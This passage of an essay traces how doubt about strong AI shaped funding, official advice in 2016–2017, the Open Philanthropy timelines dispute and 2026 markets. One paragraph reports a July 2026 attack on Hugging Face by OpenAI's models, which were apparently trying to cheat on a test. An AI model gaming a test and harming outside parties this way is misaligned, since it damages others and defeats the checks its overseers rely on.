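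The doubters had a more direct effect in two other cases. One was at IBM, which McCarthy told Aspray had purged its AI research in 1959 and did none officially until 1983. He blamed, among others, a philosopher at the company who thought AI could never work. But he also mentioned a second motive, that IBM reportedly thought machines as clever as people would be bad for its image.

The other case is neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. According to a leading textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural-network research "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result. The proofs were correct, and they showed the limits of a known method, which is where the breakthroughs argument starts. Backpropagation later overcame those limits, but when Werbos described it in 1974, there was little money to pursue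 it.

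## How doubt affected policy advice and private money since 2010

After the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers stopped calling their work AI. The ethics and safety chapter of the 2025 report from AAAI, which Stuart Russell co-chaired, says that other computer scientists were often sceptical of the field because its researchers had promised too much. Until deep learning took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and stressed how rigorous their statistics were. AI researchers also learned not to speculate about the field's future, and left that to outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

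Russell had argued against this habit for years, so he isn't neutral. But the habit matters to anyone who took advice from the field. If a government asked researchers in 2016 when strong AI might arrive, they could look foolish by saying "soon" but risked very little by saying "not for decades", so their caution was weaker evidence than it looked.

### Official advice in 2016 and 2017

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project that publishes one every five years. Its 17 authors, who included the sceptics Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. They wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".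 They also saw no general-purpose AI, since each application still took years of research and "a careful, unique construction".

The panel advised governments to acquire technical expertise at every level, spend more on studying AI's social effects, and remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy, such as laws that might stop academics from taking apart a company's system to examine it. It warned that "inappropriate regulatory activity would be a tragic mistake" and made no recommendations about general AI.

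Some researchers objected at once. In an article that gotcha! reposted, Max Tegmark called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial". Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat, but questioned whether the panel was too optimistic. The word "imminent" made the finding easy to accept, because a danger 20 years away isn't imminent but may still take 20 years to prepare for.

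A month later the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which dealt with general AI more directly. The report described a "broad chasm" between the narrow systems of the day and general AI. It endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". The covering letter called machines with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or before 2036.

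The evidence the council cited doesn't support "very unlikely". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which it mentioned, highly cited researchers typically gave strong AI an even chance by 2050. Muehlhauser reports that the same group's median date for a 10% chance was 2024. A straight line between those two points gives about 28% by 2036. The council did call the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it noted the field's long history of excessive optimism, such as Simon's chess forecast. But uncertainty is a reason to avoid confidence in late dates as well as early ones.

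The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near term whether or not those fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for more extreme problems was to work on today's security, privacy and safety problems and do some research on longer-term capabilities.

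This argument is reasonable as long as today's problems resemble the later ones and somebody notices in time when they no longer do. It fails for any precaution that takes decades to prepare, which was Russell's point about the asteroid.

To its credit, the council planned for being wrong. It recommended that officials watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders, and it listed three kinds that researchers had suggested:

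- **Broader tasks.** A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined work, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- **Unified methods.** One method does what previously took several.
- **Transfer learning.** A model applies what it learned from one task to others. The council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

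By 2023 millions of people were using language models that could translate between dozens of languages, write Russian verse and program computers, all with one method. Two of the three signs had therefore appeared within seven years, though no robot could clean a house as well as a person. This gave anyone who took the list seriously good reason to reconsider the estimate of "at least decades".

The council's report got a mixed reception from people who worried about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to study the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the council's recommendation of research on long-term risks, calling the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the report for comparing AI's promise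 with that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and suspected that the officials knew this and didn't want to alarm the public.

The Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, how recent advances in AI related to artificial general intelligence (AGI). JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) described a revolution in deep learning but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". The panel wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes the panel's view that humanlike AI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission". The panel advised the department to keep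 its spending on AGI modest, because AGI was not advancing quickly, and to give much more support to AI that augments human performance.

### How much the advice was worth

Three reports in five months reached similar conclusions, but to some extent they repeated the views of the same people. JASON quoted the Stanford panel's finding at length and called the panel "a consensus effort by a broad set of prominent AI researchers". The White House report cited the same panel and took its view of general AI from consultations with private-sector experts.

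The Stanford panel and JASON were not gloomy about AI in general. The Stanford panel expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, and JASON thought policy was holding them back more than technology was. Both were too optimistic about this narrow application. The Stanford panel was also too confident about what would remain for people. It thought they were likely to focus on things machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression".

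The third report in the Stanford series, published in November 2026 under a different panel, reads very differently. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), it lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that AI is already transforming and that people had thought were beyond its reach. It also finds that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) connects this finding with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The 2016 panel had not thought it likely that near-term systems would choose on their own to harm people. That statement may still be literally true, since the models were apparently trying to cheat on a test, but it gave readers little warning of the attack.

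It is hard to tell how much effect JASON's advice had. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in The Verge Today, said that JASON's reports are "purely advisory" but often influential. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), which does research for the Defense Department, limited a study of AI to "Narrow AI not General AI". That fits JASON's advice, but the laboratory might well have set the same limit without it.

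The advice did not cause another AI winter. The US government spent about 1.1 billion dollars on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the White House report argued for more. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". In the 1970s, doubt about general-purpose programs had helped to justify cutting a whole category of research. By 2016, narrow AI was so useful that officials could dismiss strong AI and still want to spend more on the field. The more likely harm from their doubt was a lack of preparation, since hardly anyone in government was working on how to control strong AI, which officials did not expect for decades.

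### Naming AGI as the goal

Companies that aimed for strong AI had to find backers who would ignore this consensus. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence, and an early investment came from a fund run by Peter Thiel, who was known for unusual bets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside what respectable people would discuss. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported 400 million pounds.

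When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, its founders wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. McCarthy had said much the same, but the founders took the uncertainty as a reason to have a good laboratory ready in advance. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Altman recalled that people had thought the founders were insane to talk about AGI. He said that an eminent scientist at a large company's laboratory had privately messaged reporters that the new team wasn't very good and that the talk of AGI was ridiculous.

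Early funding suggests that founders met milder doubt than their stories of mockery imply, and those stories come from people who later became rich. OpenAI's backers pledged a billion dollars at the start, although the non-profit received only about 135 million of it in donations. That was far too little for the scaling that followed, but it was a lot for a new laboratory without a product. Doubters had limited influence on private money because a company needs only a few believers, whereas a researcher applying for a government grant usually has to persuade a committee of colleagues.

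### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Philanthropists paid for much of the early research on the dangers of strong AI. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused it of having greatly underestimated how close and how dangerous strong AI was, and said these beliefs had determined its grants and crowded out better ones. He presented this as his current belief and asked people who knew the organisation to correct him.

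Yudkowsky's main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for "transformative AI" at about 2050. He also cited Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at roughly 5%. Yudkowsky said staff had told him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on such views. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces, just as the passengers start to listen, that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the next week.

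Like Moravec, Cotra started from the computing power of the brain. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with roughly the ideas of 2020, and when somebody could afford it, so her forecast did not depend on missing breakthroughs. Her date was late mostly because she thought the computation would be expensive. It was also a date for transformative AI rather than AGI. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year. Strong AI could arrive some years before or after that.

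Yudkowsky's critics replied that the published median was a poor guide to the grants. Many of the staff had expected strong AI sooner or thought it more dangerous, they said, and most of the money for AI safety went to work aimed at exactly those cases. A funder can reasonably do this without changing its forecast. Suppose it gives strong AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a grant made now would do ten times as much good if that happens as it would otherwise. The early case then accounts for

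(0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%

of the expected benefit, so the funder should give it more than half of its attention.

An earlier Open Philanthropy study partly supports the critics. In 2016 Muehlhauser concluded that people knew very little about when human-level AI would come, and gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years. He was confident that it wouldn't come within ten years, partly because the systems of the time lacked hierarchical planning and long-term memory and could not beat every game made for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. His standard was demanding, a machine that could match the typical worker in 95% of occupations, and no machine had met it by the end of 2026. His wide interval did not rule out an early date, however, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 30 million dollars. It also gave MIRI about 7.7 million in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

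The critics were also right that nearly everyone else was further off than Open Philanthropy, which was unusually quick for an outsider to take scaling seriously. Cotra had expected the first billion-dollar training runs in about 2025. Two years after that forecast, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive run up to 2024 would cost 35 million dollars, and that the figure would reach only 100 million by 2030. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than 100 million.

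Yudkowsky answered that being less wrong than the superforecasters did not justify a method he had called invalid at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, had put different numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people chose their numbers to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both probably happen, and a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 is more useful for finding out why people disagree than for choosing a date.

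Neither side proved its case about whether long timelines misdirected the grants. Yudkowsky would need to name projects that Open Philanthropy rejected because of its timelines and that would have made a difference. The replies relied mostly on what people remembered about their colleagues' beliefs. Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is stronger. A foundation can hedge its grants privately, but outsiders who saw only the published forecast would have learned that the experts most worried about AI expected a wait of about 30 years. One participant in the dispute recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took much earlier dates seriously but asked for secrecy, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous.

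### Why outsiders dismissed the warnings

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes going to a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He expected to hear about malaria nets and animal welfare, but most people wanted to talk about AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that a good movement was wasting its effort on a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

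He thinks part of his mistake was relying on mainstream institutions. He had reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and insurers and banks would be preparing for a shock. He saw none of this and took it as evidence that nothing was coming. But the researchers had learned from the AI winters not to speculate in public, and the institutions largely followed the researchers, so each group was reassured by the others' silence.

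Matthews now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and three of the people he thanks for comments helped him with an earlier draft, so he has reasons to think well of this community. He also remembers the people at the conference who went on to do important work, such as Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic. Looking only at forecasters who succeeded would make forecasting seem more reliable than it is. He partly allows for this by mentioning the Extropians, a group of futurists whose forecasts turned out badly. He still doubts predictions of 30% yearly economic growth, and concludes only that people should listen to AI forecasters before rejecting their claims, not that the forecasters are always right.

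### Money for people who doubt scaling

Since ChatGPT's success, some sceptics have complained that belief in strong AI attracts plenty of money, but for the wrong research. François Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. He said OpenAI had stopped publishing its best research and other companies had followed, so people could no longer build on one another's ideas. He also blamed it for setting off a rush into language models, which had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought the field had progressed faster in 2015 and 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they were exploring more directions.

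Chollet's complaint about secrecy is easy to believe, since Google researchers had published the transformer for everyone to use. His complaint about money is harder to assess. According to the annual survey covered in The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), private AI investment in the United States was 285.9 billion dollars in 2025. If only 1% of that went to other approaches, they would still receive more than twice what the US government spent on all unclassified AI research in 2015. They could therefore have more money than before even if language models took almost all of it. Chollet's point applies better to people, because a talented researcher who joins a language-model team stops working on other approaches.

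François Chollet and Mike Knoop tried to draw some of that talent back with a prize of more than $1 million for progress on the first ARC test, and required winners to publish their methods. Knoop expected the test to take years to solve, but OpenAI's o3 passed the 85% target six months later, although it used far more computing power than the competition allowed.

By then investors were also paying for alternatives. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, raised a billion dollars in September 2024 and another two billion the following April, at a valuation of 32 billion. Sutskever would soon say publicly that the age of scaling was ending. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to build the world models that LeCun thinks language models lack. Research-first companies had raised 23 billion dollars. Spread over two years, that is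 about 11.5 billion a year, or roughly 4% of American private investment in AI in 2025.

These sums show that someone who doubts scaling can now raise a fortune, which no sceptic could have done in 1974, but the investors may not share the doubt. If a company that built strong AI would be worth a trillion dollars, a 3.2% chance of success would justify a $32 billion valuation, ignoring how long investors would have to wait. An investor who is fairly sure that scaling will work may still want a small stake in the alternative. Backers of both companies were also paying for founders with extraordinary records, so a less famous researcher with the same idea might have raised nothing.

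### The market falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers' shares did worse, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November.

When tech stocks fell in 2026, investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). These worries were not a loss of faith in AI itself. *L’intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi”, l’allarme di Stanford*, on Beppe Grillo's blog, notes a similar concern in the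 third Stanford report, which found that the returns on AI investment were still hard to see in aggregate economic data. The same panel thought AI had advanced faster than almost anyone predicted.

The timing also suggests that investors had not stopped believing in the technology. The fall came two months after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two weeks later. If doubts about what AI could do had caused the fall, the proof of such a famous conjecture should have reversed some of it, but on 4 December the Nasdaq closed about half a per cent below its level on 5 November. Investors were also still willing to back a company that was openly trying to build very powerful AI. Anthropic sold about 81 billion dollars of shares on 19 November, and although the price dipped below the offer within a week, it was about 45% above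 it by 4 December.

Investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. If several companies can build equally capable models, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit will go to customers. A data centre financed on the assumption of high prices would then lose money even if its models could do any job. So an investor might sell because they think strong AI is further off than expected, or because they think it is coming but nobody will make much profit from it.

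A long slump in funding could still delay strong AI. It would give people who think progress depends mainly on larger training runs reason to push back their forecasts. Those who think a few ideas are missing would have less reason to, because researchers can test many ideas on small models, and a company that can no longer outspend its rivals may have to look for a better method.
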